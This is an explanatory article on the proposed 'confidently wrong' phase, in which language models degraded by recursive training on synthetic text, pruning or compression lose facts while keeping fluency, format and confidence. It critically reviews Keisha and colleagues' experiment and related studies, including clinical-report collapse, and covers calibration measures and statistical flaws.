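# The "confidently wrong" phase: how language models can lose facts while keeping fluency, format and confidence

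## What it means for a model to be knowledgeable, fluent, obedient to format and confident

The "confidently wrong" phase is a proposed stage in the decline of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can decline when developers train it on text that other models wrote, train it further on a narrow subject, or shrink it to save memory. According to this proposal, the model loses facts first, while its sentences stay fluent, its answers keep the requested form and its confidence stays high. Its output turns into obvious nonsense only after more damage.

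One history question shows both kinds of failure. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on text that included its own output, and tested it after each round. The question asked what had motivated the Spanish in the Americas, and it came with a passage about Hernando Cortés and four possible answers. When a quarter of the training text was synthetic, the model began with the right answer, "Expanding territories under Spanish control", at a probability of 0.999. Six rounds later it answered "Escaping oppression at home", at 0.936. When all the training text was synthetic, the model produced a fragment about the Holy Church of the Holy Cross in the sixth round, at 0.013, and a long repetitive string by the tenth, at 0.002. The repetitive string is obviously wrong, but "Escaping oppression at home" is plausible enough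 that a reader has to know some history or check the passage to reject it. Keisha and colleagues named the stage of well-formed but false answers and placed it between reliable answering and incoherence.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

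p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are each below 1, so long answers get tiny probabilities. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens.

No step in this procedure checks whether a statement is true. The model's factual knowledge comes from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a body of text, often trillions of tokens long. The model learns spelling, grammar and facts such as the capital of France through this one objective. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, selected dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. A further step may reward the answers that people prefer.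 Much of a chatbot's habit of answering in the format the user asked for comes from fine-tuning.

### Facts: recall and recognition

A researcher can test a fact by recall, asking "What is the capital of France?" with no options, or by recognition, asking "Is Paris the capital of France?" or listing four cities. Recognition is easier, but only partly because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts that no earlier training text could have contained, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to verify these facts before they could produce them, and for a while verification could be well above chance while production was near zero. Even an undamaged model can therefore recognize facts that it fails to recall.

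A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when prompted with the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four free-standing questions about it, two of which run in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. In both cases the model must be right in more than half of its gradable attempts. On 2,150 facts, frontier models such as GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% unless they first wrote out intermediate reasoning. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) similarly argues that when a fine-tuned model gets worse at answering unaided, it is failing to produce the answers but may still have the facts.

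Unless graders mark vague answers separately, a model that gets vaguer under damage is hard to tell from one that gets things wrong. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a model when the Azores were discovered, before and after pruning (removing some of its weights to shrink it). The intact model answered "Around 1427". The pruned one answered "the 15th century", which they counted as incorrect, though it still chose the right date from a list. The year 1427 is in the fifteenth century, so the second answer is vaguer but not false. Calderon and colleagues gave their graders a separate label for answers that are right at a different level of detail.

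The question about the Spanish is a recognition test, because the model saw all four answers. So is the version that Keisha and colleagues call short-answer, which drops the letters A to D but still prints the options. The question also came with a passage, so it tests reading as well as memory. A falling score on such items could mean that the model has lost facts, or that it has become worse at using the text in the prompt.

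### Fluency and format

The usual number for fluency is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 20 tokens. Keisha and colleagues compute perplexity both on a fixed set of human-written text and on the model's own output. The two can differ, since a model stuck in a loop easily predicts its own repetitions. Perplexity on human text also does not separate grammar from knowledge, because a model that has forgotten a date will predict that date badly.

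Grammar tests come closer to measuring fluency alone. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The test doesn't measure truth, and a false sentence like "The capital of France is London" is still grammatical. To identify output that is no longer language, Keisha and colleagues used a cruder tool, a classifier that sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean.

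Format adherence is the easiest of the four properties to check by program. IFEval, a common test of instruction following, uses only instructions that software can verify, such as a minimum number of words. A developer whose program reads the model's answers may check only that each one is valid JSON, a standard layout for structured data. Neither check tests whether the content is correct. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of compressed models on business tasks, found that at least 99.9% of the answers in two classification tasks were valid JSON, so the failures there were wrong answers in the right format. The study attributes this validity to the schema, a template for the permitted fields. When the surrounding software enforces a format in this way, the model's adherence to it reveals little about the model itself.

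Damaged models can also lose the format while keeping the fact, which is the reverse of the confidently wrong phase. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, asked damaged models to write an answer twice with a comma between the copies. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke this template, and 79% of the outputs that broke it still contained the right answer.

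### Four things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for several measurements, which can disagree. The most common is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, such as the 0.936 in the history example. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times with sampling on and count how often the answers agree. A fourth measurement is tone, meaning whether the text hedges, refuses or asserts, and this is what readers mostly respond to.

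*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that answer probability has the advantage of not depending on the model's ability to report its own uncertainty. But it does depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five models on four sets of questions and measured their probability, changing only the text before the answer. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, even though the answers and their errors were the same. Comparisons of a model's confidence before and after damage therefore have to keep the prompt constant, or the prompt may account for the whole difference.

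According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage, whether or not they are right. It therefore means little if such a model still states 95% after damage, because it would have stated 95% for nearly any answer before.

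*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement across samples does not guarantee correctness either. Tone is the hardest sign of confidence to measure, and it matters most in everyday use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the generated text, not the probabilities behind it. A model could become less certain by its probabilities and still keep the same assured tone.

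Keisha and colleagues track another measure of confidence, the greedy rate, which is the share of answers in which every token was the model's top choice. A top choice may have 99% of the probability or 30%, so answer probability can fall sharply while the greedy rate stays steady. From here on, "confidence" means answer probability unless otherwise stated.

### Calibration, discrimination and temperature

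A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence.

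A model that gives 100 answers, all at 0.9 confidence, and gets 90 right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. If the model is then damaged so that only 60 answers are right while its confidence stays at 0.9, the ECE rises to 0.30. Lowering every confidence score to 0.6 returns the ECE to 0, but the scores are all the same, so they can't be used to tell which 40 answers are wrong.

The missing property is discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table adds a case where the damaged model does discriminate. It also adds the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right,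 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Model | Confidence | Right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.9 on all 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Damaged | 0.9 on all 100 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Damaged, confidence lowered | 0.6 on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Damaged, but discriminating | 0.8 on the 60 right, 0.3 on the 40 wrong | 60 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.06 |

The model with a uniform 0.6 has a better ECE than the discriminating one, but a user would much rather have the discriminating one, because a threshold at 0.5 would catch every error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that predicting the overall accuracy for every item is enough to push ECE towards zero. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this strategy.

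In practice, people lower a model's confidence by adjusting a single number, the temperature T. They divide the model's raw scores by T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The order of the options within a question stays the same, so the model's top choice does too. Changing the temperature can somewhat alter how different questions rank by confidence, but it doesn't generally fix poor discrimination between right and wrong answers.

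Even undamaged models can need a lot of this correction. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 600 multiple-choice questions. The model's average confidence was 0.963 and its accuracy 0.573, for an ECE of 0.391. Dividing the scores by about 10.5, a value fitted on half of the questions, reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.074. Raw ECE is a poor guide to damage in a model this overconfident, because its confidence has almost no room to rise and anything that lowers it will count as an improvement, even if the confidence is no more trustworthy. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrate the intact model first and measure drift from there.

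### What would count as evidence for a phase

In the "confidently wrong" phase, a model's factual accuracy has clearly dropped but its fluency, format and confidence have not. Testing for this phase requires measuring all four on the same model at several levels of damage, starting with none. A single fluent but false answer is not enough evidence, because undamaged models also produce such answers. If the model loses format before accuracy, or its confidence falls along with its accuracy, then it had no such phase under that damage.

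Comparisons between abilities also have to account for guessing. When accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, a model loses half of its margin over chance on four-option questions, but only about 35% on open questions, where guessing earns nothing. Wang and Bagci correct for this by calculating the share of ability left as (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ), where a(d) is accuracy at damage d and κ is chance accuracy. They could recompute 13 published rankings of which tasks fail first, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format.

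Their experiment comes close to the right design. They damaged eight models in seven ways at increasing strength and posed 16 tasks in four formats: choosing among candidates, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON and writing it twice. They recorded template failures separately from wrong content. The damaged models' errors were fluent answers in the requested form, and confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Both results support the existence of a confidently wrong phase, although the confidence result came from an analysis they had not planned in advance. They did not run a grammar test like BLiMP, and their conclusions cover only short answers. On four longer tasks, including IFEval, the order in which abilities failed was much less stable.

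Their results also raise a doubt about the word "phase". Exponential curves fit most of their short-answer data well, with each ability decaying at its own rate as damage grows. If this pattern is general, the confidently wrong phase is a range of damage where factual accuracy is already low and the other abilities are still high, with no sharp starting point. Where the range begins depends on how large a drop researchers choose to count, which they should decide before seeing the results. Locating the boundary also takes repeated runs. When Wang and Bagci applied the same kind of random damage twice at the same strength, changing only the random seed, accuracy on the same measure differed by a median of 0.117, so a boundary based on one run of one model could easily be an accident.

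## The recursive-training experiment that named the phase

Keisha and colleagues, from University College London and the company Holistic AI, posted their study in September 2025, and it appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers already knew that models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare content and later become repetitive, a decline known as model collapse. The team believed few had looked at what happens to factual answers during that decline.

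### The training loop

Keisha and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B IT, a model with about a billion weights that Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The training text came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut it into 37,512 pieces of 64 tokens, each two or three sentences long, and kept 8,000. In every generation, they left a fixed share of the pieces unchanged and gave the rest to the current model as prompts. The model wrote a 64-token continuation of each prompt, which replaced the prompt in the training text. The synthetic share was 25%, 50% or 100%. Even at 100%, some human influence remained, because the model was always continuing a human prompt.

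Training then lasted half an epoch, so the model saw half of the pieces, about 256,000 tokens, once. The team kept the training this short so that the decline would be slow enough to follow. Some runs lasted 15 generations. After each generation, the model answered 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The subjects were global facts, world religions, and high school geography, US history and world history.

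It isn't clear whether each generation started again from Google's original weights or continued from the previous generation's. Keisha and colleagues write that they fine-tune "the base model" each time, which suggests a restart, but they also describe small updates that let the model drift. Other experiments give conflicting results on how much this matters. *SIGMA* (2026) ran a similar loop on 64-token pieces of technical text for 50 generations, and its main index of response variety fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found no difference in word variety or perplexity for one small model over its first few generations. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found that models that inherit their weights keep more of what they know, as long as the facts don't change. So we can't safely guess whether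 the unstated choice sped up or slowed Gemma's decline.

### Three stages and one numerical boundary

Keisha and colleagues call the whole process knowledge collapse and divide it into stages. In Stage A, "Knowledge Preservation", the model answers reliably and follows instructions. In Stage B, also called "Knowledge Collapse", the model enters the confidently wrong phase, in which factual accuracy deteriorates but it still answers in the requested form. In Stage C, "Instruction-following Collapse", accuracy approaches chance, at 0.28 or below, and the output becomes incoherent. According to the main text, the model reached Stage B late in the run with 25% synthetic text and around the middle with 50%. With 100%, it reached Stage B early and then went on to Stage C.

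Only Stage C has a number attached. Nobody can say from these definitions how far accuracy has to fall before Stage B begins, and small test sets make the start harder still to locate. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 100 questions this is 5 points at an accuracy of 50% and 4 points at 80%. Comparisons between generations are a little more precise because the questions stay the same. Even so, if ten answers turned from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the net drop of 6 points would have a standard error of almost 4. The Stage C boundary is also imprecise, since a model guessing blindly among four options would score above 0.28 on 100 questions about one time in five. Part of the problem is common across the field. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues complain in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that collapse studies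 use varying measures and lack standard tools.

"Reliable" also overstates how accurate the starting model was. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the unmodified model 38.8% overall on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 80.2% on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions. The model already got most exam questions wrong while following most instructions about form before any recursive training, so only an increase in well-formed errors could be evidence of a new stage.

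Fluency also declined somewhat in Stage B. The gibberish classifier recorded a progressive decline in the model's continuations of Wikipedia text at all three synthetic shares. The average score that another Google model gave the answers fell from 1.8 to 1.2 at the 25% and 50% shares. (The team describes the scoring scale as 1 to 3 in one place and 1 to 5 in another.) The team interprets the falling scores as a loss of facts while surface quality held, but a single score for answer quality cannot separate factual accuracy from surface quality.

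### The Cortés question

The clearest evidence for Stage B is the history question about Spanish motives in the Americas, which the team tracked across all three synthetic shares. Every answer marked "wrong" in the table is "Escaping oppression at home". The numbers are the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

| Generation | 25% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
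| 0 | right, 0.999 | right, 0.999 | wrong, 0.907 |
| 4 | right, 0.945 | wrong, 0.928 | fragment, 0.078 |
| 6 | wrong, 0.936 | wrong, 0.979 | fragment, 0.013 |
| 10 | wrong, 0.982 | wrong, 0.927 | gibberish, 0.002 |
| 12 | wrong, 0.957 | wrong, 0.928 | gibberish, 0.006 |

In the 25% column, the wrong answer at generation 10 has a higher probability than the right answer at generation 4, so no confidence threshold could have kept the right answer and rejected the wrong one. The wording was also confident. At generation 6, the model followed its wrong answer with a sentence beginning "The text explicitly states", as if the passage about Cortés supported it.

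In the top row, the answer and its probability are different in the 100% column. This is inconsistent, because generation 0 is supposed to be the unmodified model, which does not depend on the synthetic share, so its answer should be the same in all three columns. The team does not comment on the difference. The row might be mislabelled and show the first trained generation, or the team might have used another prompt or copied the wrong output.

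This matters because "Escaping oppression at home", at 0.907, is the only confidently wrong answer in the 100% column. If the label is correct, the error came before any damage and is not evidence about collapse. If the entry belongs to a later generation, it would show that the model trained only on synthetic data passed briefly through Stage B.

Keisha and colleagues give two accounts of training on purely synthetic text. In the main text, the model moves quickly from Stage A to Stage B and then to Stage C. In an appendix, they write that this training "bypasses this intermediate stage" and leads directly to Stage C. Another appendix passage likewise describes the model losing factual and linguistic competence at the same time, by generation 5.

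Their samples suggest a third order. At generation 4, the model could no longer answer the Cortés question in the right form and produced a fragment about "a brutal and brutal spectacle". But at generation 5, it continued a Wikipedia prompt with grammatical prose about ports and naval power, and the endless loop of "neighboring kingdoms" appeared only in the sample from generation 8. Judging by these few examples, the model lost the answer format while it could still write sentences, which doesn't fit the confidently wrong phase.

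### Confidence on average, and the mudras question

One question cannot show that confidence stays high in general. The team relies on the greedy rate to support that broader claim, but this rate can stay high while the probabilities behind it fall. The team reports no expected calibration error, AUROC or reliability diagram (a plot of accuracy against confidence), though these would have needed little extra computation because the team was already computing probabilities for the answer options. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the model's wrong answers were typically as confident as the one about Cortés.

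A second example shows the opposite. The team asked models to choose another name for mudras, a feature of Buddhist art, from hand gestures (the correct answer), saints, religious clothing and temples. Some of the models were trained on general Wikipedia text and the others on text selected for its relevance to world religions.

| Generation | General text | Religion text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | hand gestures, 0.960 | hand gestures, 0.960 |
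| 2 | religious clothing, 0.509 | hand gestures, 0.961 |
| 4 | hand gestures, 0.844 | hand gestures, 0.994 |
| 6 | hand gestures, 0.714 | hand gestures, 0.989 |
| 8 | hand gestures, 0.660 | hand gestures, 0.975 |
| 10 | religious clothing, 0.655 | hand gestures, 0.918 |
| 12 | religious clothing, 0.741 | hand gestures, 0.918 |
| 15 | religious clothing, 0.176 | all four options, 0.629 |

Under general training, confidence dropped to 0.509 when the model first answered wrongly, recovered when it was right again, and then fell while it was still right. It never returned to its starting level. Seeing these probabilities would have given a user some warning, but an imperfect one, since the last right answer and the wrong one after it had almost the same probability (0.660 and 0.655). Keisha and colleagues describe an "early confidence collapse" in this regime as a whole. If accuracy and confidence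 fell together there, the general-text run in their third experiment doesn't fit their description of Stage B, although they present it as support for the three stages.

### The effect of prompt format

The second experiment tested whether the timing of the collapse depends on the prompt format. It used US history questions and a model trained with 50% synthetic text. The zero-shot prompt gave the question with four lettered options, and the few-shot prompt put three solved examples before it. The short-answer prompt listed the options without letters. The model collapsed by generation 6 with few-shot prompts (average accuracy over ten generations was 0.41), by generation 7 with zero-shot prompts (0.58), and by generation 8 with short-answer prompts (0.72).

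Keisha and colleagues present the short-answer format as a test of factual recall, but it lists the options, so it tests recognition. Their example of the conversion also changes the question, from which term refers to enlightened beings in Buddhism to what "Arhats" means.

The prompts were not used in training, so the differences between formats must come from the testing. If a model is near chance with solved examples in the prompt but still well above chance without them, it has kept facts that the few-shot test fails to reveal. A collapse on that test at generation 6 therefore doesn't show when the model lost its knowledge. The team suggests that solved examples expose surface patterns, which the damaged model imitates instead of answering. Prompt length could also explain the result, because three solved history questions with their passages run to several hundred tokens, and the model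 had trained in every generation on 64-token pieces. The team did not test either explanation.

The statistics behind this result contain errors. The team used an analysis of variance, which compares how much scores differ between formats with how much they differ among repeated scores for the same format and generation. The comparison yields a number called F, and a large F means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Their table gives a sum of squares of 0.268745 with 2 degrees of freedom for format, and 0.081324 with 270 for the remaining variation. From these,

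F = (0.268745 / 2) / (0.081324 / 270) ≈ 446

The paper reports an F of 89.43 for format. The same calculation almost exactly reproduces the table's other two F values, for generation and for the interaction of format and generation, so only the format row doesn't match. An F of 446 would be even stronger evidence that format matters, so this slip alone does not undermine the finding.

The three averages are a bigger problem. The degrees of freedom imply 300 accuracy scores, or 100 per format if the groups were equal. Averages of 0.41, 0.58 and 0.72 would then require a sum of squares of

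100 × [ (0.41 − 0.57)² + (0.58 − 0.57)² + (0.72 − 0.57)² ] ≈ 4.8

That is about 18 times the figure in the table, so the table and the averages cannot describe the same data. The 0.72 also looks high. To average 0.72 and still fall to chance by generation 8, short-answer accuracy would have to average more than 0.8 until then. That is possible on questions that come with a passage, but would be surprising for a model that scores 38.8% on the whole exam. The order of the three formats may well be real, but the sizes of the differences can't be used until someone recomputes them from the raw scores.

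### Training on one subject as a remedy

In the third experiment, Keisha and colleagues tried to slow the collapse by restricting the training text to one subject. They selected Wikipedia segments close in meaning to the MMLU questions on world religions, ran the recursive loop on them, and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by 0.00054 per generation, compared with 0.00837 for general text, which the team describes as a 15-fold improvement. Over 15 generations, that amounts to a loss of less than 1 percentage point with religion text and almost 13 with general text. Perplexity rose to 35 with religion text and to about 170 with general text.

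The difference between the two slopes is much better supported than the ratio. The variance table for this experiment fits one accuracy score per generation, from 0 to 15, in each regime. On that reading, the standard error of each slope is

√( 0.00038 / 340 ) ≈ 0.001

where 0.00038 is the variance left over around the fitted lines and 340 is the sum of squared distances of the 16 generations from their midpoint. The general-text loss is about eight times its standard error. The religion-text loss is only half of its own, so the true slope could be zero or even slightly positive. Dividing by a number that close to zero gives an unstable result. With a plausible range for the smaller slope, the improvement could be threefold or have no upper limit.

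The reported size of the training set is also puzzling. The team kept the 100 best-matching segments of about 64 tokens and reports packing them into 8,000 training blocks of 64 tokens, with duplicates removed. But 100 such segments contain roughly 6,400 tokens, enough for only 100 blocks. Filling 8,000 blocks takes 512,000 tokens, so each segment would have to appear about 80 times, which removing duplicates should have prevented. The team also spot-checked "100 randomly selected segments", which makes little sense if there were only 100 to select from. They may have kept far more segments than they state, but 8,000 distinct blocks would be more than a fifth of all the 64-token pieces in WikiText-2, a lot for a corpus focused on religion.

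If the segments did repeat, the remedy might have little to do with subject matter. A model that trains repeatedly on the same few passages may soon learn to predict them and then change very little, which would protect its accuracy on religion and perhaps on everything else. A useful control would be an equally narrow corpus on another subject, such as geography, followed by the same religion test, but the experiment had none. In the checklist attached to the paper, the team acknowledges that the benefit does not extend to questions outside the chosen domain.

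Training within one subject is not always enough to keep a model from losing facts. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) trained successive models on their predecessors' answers to medical research questions. The models still got worse at naming the correct diseases and chemicals, and the supplied context supported fewer of their answers. This doesn't contradict a slower decline in Keisha and colleagues' setting, because the experiment used answers instead of encyclopedia text.

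### Causes other than the synthetic text

The biomedical study also trained a comparison model on the original human data in every generation. Keisha and colleagues did not, and their lowest synthetic share was 25%. Their experiment took Gemma 3 1B IT, which had learned to answer questions in a chat format, and trained it on pieces of encyclopedia text in each generation. That could weaken its tendency to answer questions even if all the text were human-written. The faster decline at higher synthetic shares suggests that the synthetic text caused some of it, but without a 0% run we can't tell how much.

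The sampling method may also have contributed. Keisha and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so that differences would reflect the training and not luck. Liu and Han found that fixing the seed can cause a rapid collapse. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every prompt the same sequence of random draws. If the next generation reuses the seed, sampling favors the same words again, and training reinforces them each time. In one small model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When the seed changed between generations, the share ended at 0.95.

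Keisha and colleagues do not name the program they used to generate text or explain how they applied the seeds, so this explanation is only a possibility. Liu and Han also saw three models become incoherent without a shared seed, so Gemma could have broken down without one.

It is also unclear how often the team repeated each training run. The variance table for prompt formats implies ten scores for each combination of format and generation, but the team doesn't explain what the ten were. Repeating runs is feasible at this scale. Le trained ten generations of a smaller model five times per condition on the same Wikipedia corpus, also in 64-token pieces. The models kept 59% of their rare words with no human text and 81% with 30% human text, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Le counted words and didn't test the models with factual questions, so the experiment can't confirm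 Stage B, but it is an example of a well-replicated result of this kind.

Later authors have nevertheless treated the order of failure as settled. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment to support a general rule: "Surface fluency is the last thing to go." Its own small test, which involved no recursion, found no loss of facts after training on text that was 70% synthetic. Myakala and colleagues attribute that result to a flaw in the test's design.

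The evidence from Keisha and colleagues supports the narrower claim that recursive training can produce a model that is fluent, follows the required format, and is confident but wrong. On the Cortés question, at seven checkpoints across two synthetic shares, a small model gave the same false answer in recognizable form with a probability above 0.92. These observations do not depend on the faulty variance table or the puzzling religion corpus. They do not show how many questions produce this result, how far accuracy must fall before it appears, or whether a larger model would behave the same way.

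## Other experiments with models trained on model output

Keisha and colleagues tested one small model, and other recursive-training studies don't always find the same order of loss. Experiments with medical reports come closest to showing the confidently wrong phase. In studies that track grammar and facts in the same models, which declines first depends on the training text.

### Medical reports

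He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generations of models on several kinds of clinical text. They trained the first model, generation 0, on real documents and then had it write synthetic ones. For each of the next four generations, they took the original pretrained model again and trained it only on the previous generation's output. Because every generation started from the same pretrained weights, damage could pass from one to the next only through the text.

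One version used 9,781 chest X-rays. The images stayed real, and only the reports in the training data became synthetic. In the table, "false reassurance" means a report of no acute findings when the X-ray shows a life-threatening condition.

| | Generation 0 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average report length | about 68 words | about 68 words |
| Different words across all reports | 8,186 | 94 |
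| Unique reports | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Critical findings detected | 80% | 8% |
| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |

A doctor who reads one of the late reports sees a normal length, familiar phrases and a conclusion that is true of many patients. The fault becomes obvious when someone compares a hundred reports, because patients with pneumonia, heart failure and lung masses all get the same text. If the team calculated the 0.9% over the whole set, there were about 88 different reports for 9,781 X-rays. An auditor could find this repetition without any medical knowledge, but finding the fault in a single report would require looking at the X-ray.

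This looks like a confidently wrong phase, but the design protected the model's fluency, because He and colleagues froze the language model that wrote the reports and trained only the parts that process the image. They also required every report to be 80 to 120 tokens long, which helps explain the steady length. The experiment shows that a model can keep writing normal-looking reports after it has stopped responding to the image, but it can't show that facts disappear before fluency, because the weights responsible for most of the fluency never changed.

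Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The share of reports that call the X-ray normal rises to about 95%, but the starting value is 60% in a figure caption and 40.1% in the text. The overall safety score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, or 55%, in its caption, but by 70% in the text. The false reassurance rate of 40.3% is hard to reconcile with 95% normal reports unless it is a share of all reports, not just those on dangerous X-rays.

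The worst conflict concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In one passage the model's detection rate falls from 82% to 30%, and in another the model reports the condition in 95.2% of all images, up from 34.2%. Exactly the same share of reports, 95.2%, call the X-ray normal, which a report of a collapsed lung should not do. The scoring method may explain this. The team's software searched for the names of conditions and looked for a negation only in the 30 characters before each one. In a stock sentence like "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" is too far back, so the software would count a healthy lung as a collapsed one. The pneumothorax figures are therefore unusable, but the counts of unique reports and different words don't depend on this software.

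### What the physicians changed, and what "confidence" meant

Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until the summaries were fit for clinical use. They did not know which generation had produced which summary. In this part of the study, generation 1 was trained on real summaries, so it serves as the undamaged baseline. The physicians changed 56.8% of the text in generation 1, 65.4% in generation 2, and 87.6% on average in generations 3 and 4.

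The baseline was already poor, since more than half of its text needed changing. The 95% confidence interval for generation 1 runs from 46.9% to 66.7%, so the clear deterioration came only with generation 3. The amount of editing doesn't distinguish false statements from missing or badly written ones. The physicians also knew they were supposed to find faults. He et al. suspect that a doctor in a hurry could miss errors in fluent text, but they didn't test this.

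They describe the later models as falsely confident, partly because of the reassuring wording and partly because the models have low perplexity on their own text. In an experiment with written radiology reports, a fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 1/1.08, or 0.93. Its perplexity on real reports was 211.5. But a model that keeps writing the same report will give that report a high probability whether or not it fits the patient. The team did not compare the probabilities the models assigned to individual diagnoses with how often those diagnoses were right, so the study provides no evidence about calibration in the usual sense.

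In other documents, form and content declined together. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on glaucoma patients' records, which have 12 standard sections. Over the generations, the generated records lost some of those sections, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. The vocabulary more than tripled because irrelevant words appeared. A smaller model trained on a mixed set of 790 clinical notes eventually wrote consecutive sentences with almost no shared topic. A reader could notice the missing sections or the unrelated sentences in a single document.

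Usable advice in discharge instructions, such as when to take a medicine or return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words, and generic courtesies replaced it. A patient might not notice the loss because the courtesies are not false, but omitting advice is a different failure from giving a wrong answer about Cortés.

### Grammar and facts on the same models

Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, come closer to a direct comparison. They tested whether they could slow collapse by making training ignore tokens that a model already predicts with high confidence. For comparison, they also trained baseline models in the ordinary way, and they tracked several abilities over six stages. The models were versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion weights. At each stage, the current model rewrote all the earlier training text, the team added the same amount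 of new human text as at every other stage, and training continued from the existing weights. The human share of the text fell from 100% at the first stage to about a sixth at the last.

BLiMP measured grammar, and HellaSwag measured common sense by having the model choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. For facts, the team used the training text to build a test of whether the model gives a true continuation more probability than a false one, for instance that an album was the band Slayer's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin rather than the first. The table uses only facts from the oldest portion of text, which the models had rewritten most often. The percentages in brackets, calculated with Wang and Bagci's formula, are the share of each ability left after correcting for guessing.

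| Training text and model | Grammar | Common sense | Oldest facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Llama | 75.1 → 63.3 (53%) | 58.5 → 45.7 (62%) | 80.3 → 64.3 (47%) |
| Wikipedia, Gemma | 71.2 → 61.2 (53%) | 63.9 → 52.4 (70%) | 78.5 → 65.2 (53%) |
| Mixed, Llama | 76.3 → 72.1 (84%) | 63.1 → 52.0 (71%) | 82.8 → 66.0 (49%) |
| Mixed, Gemma | 73.1 → 71.0 (91%) | 65.0 → 53.4 (71%) | 82.4 → 68.2 (56%) |

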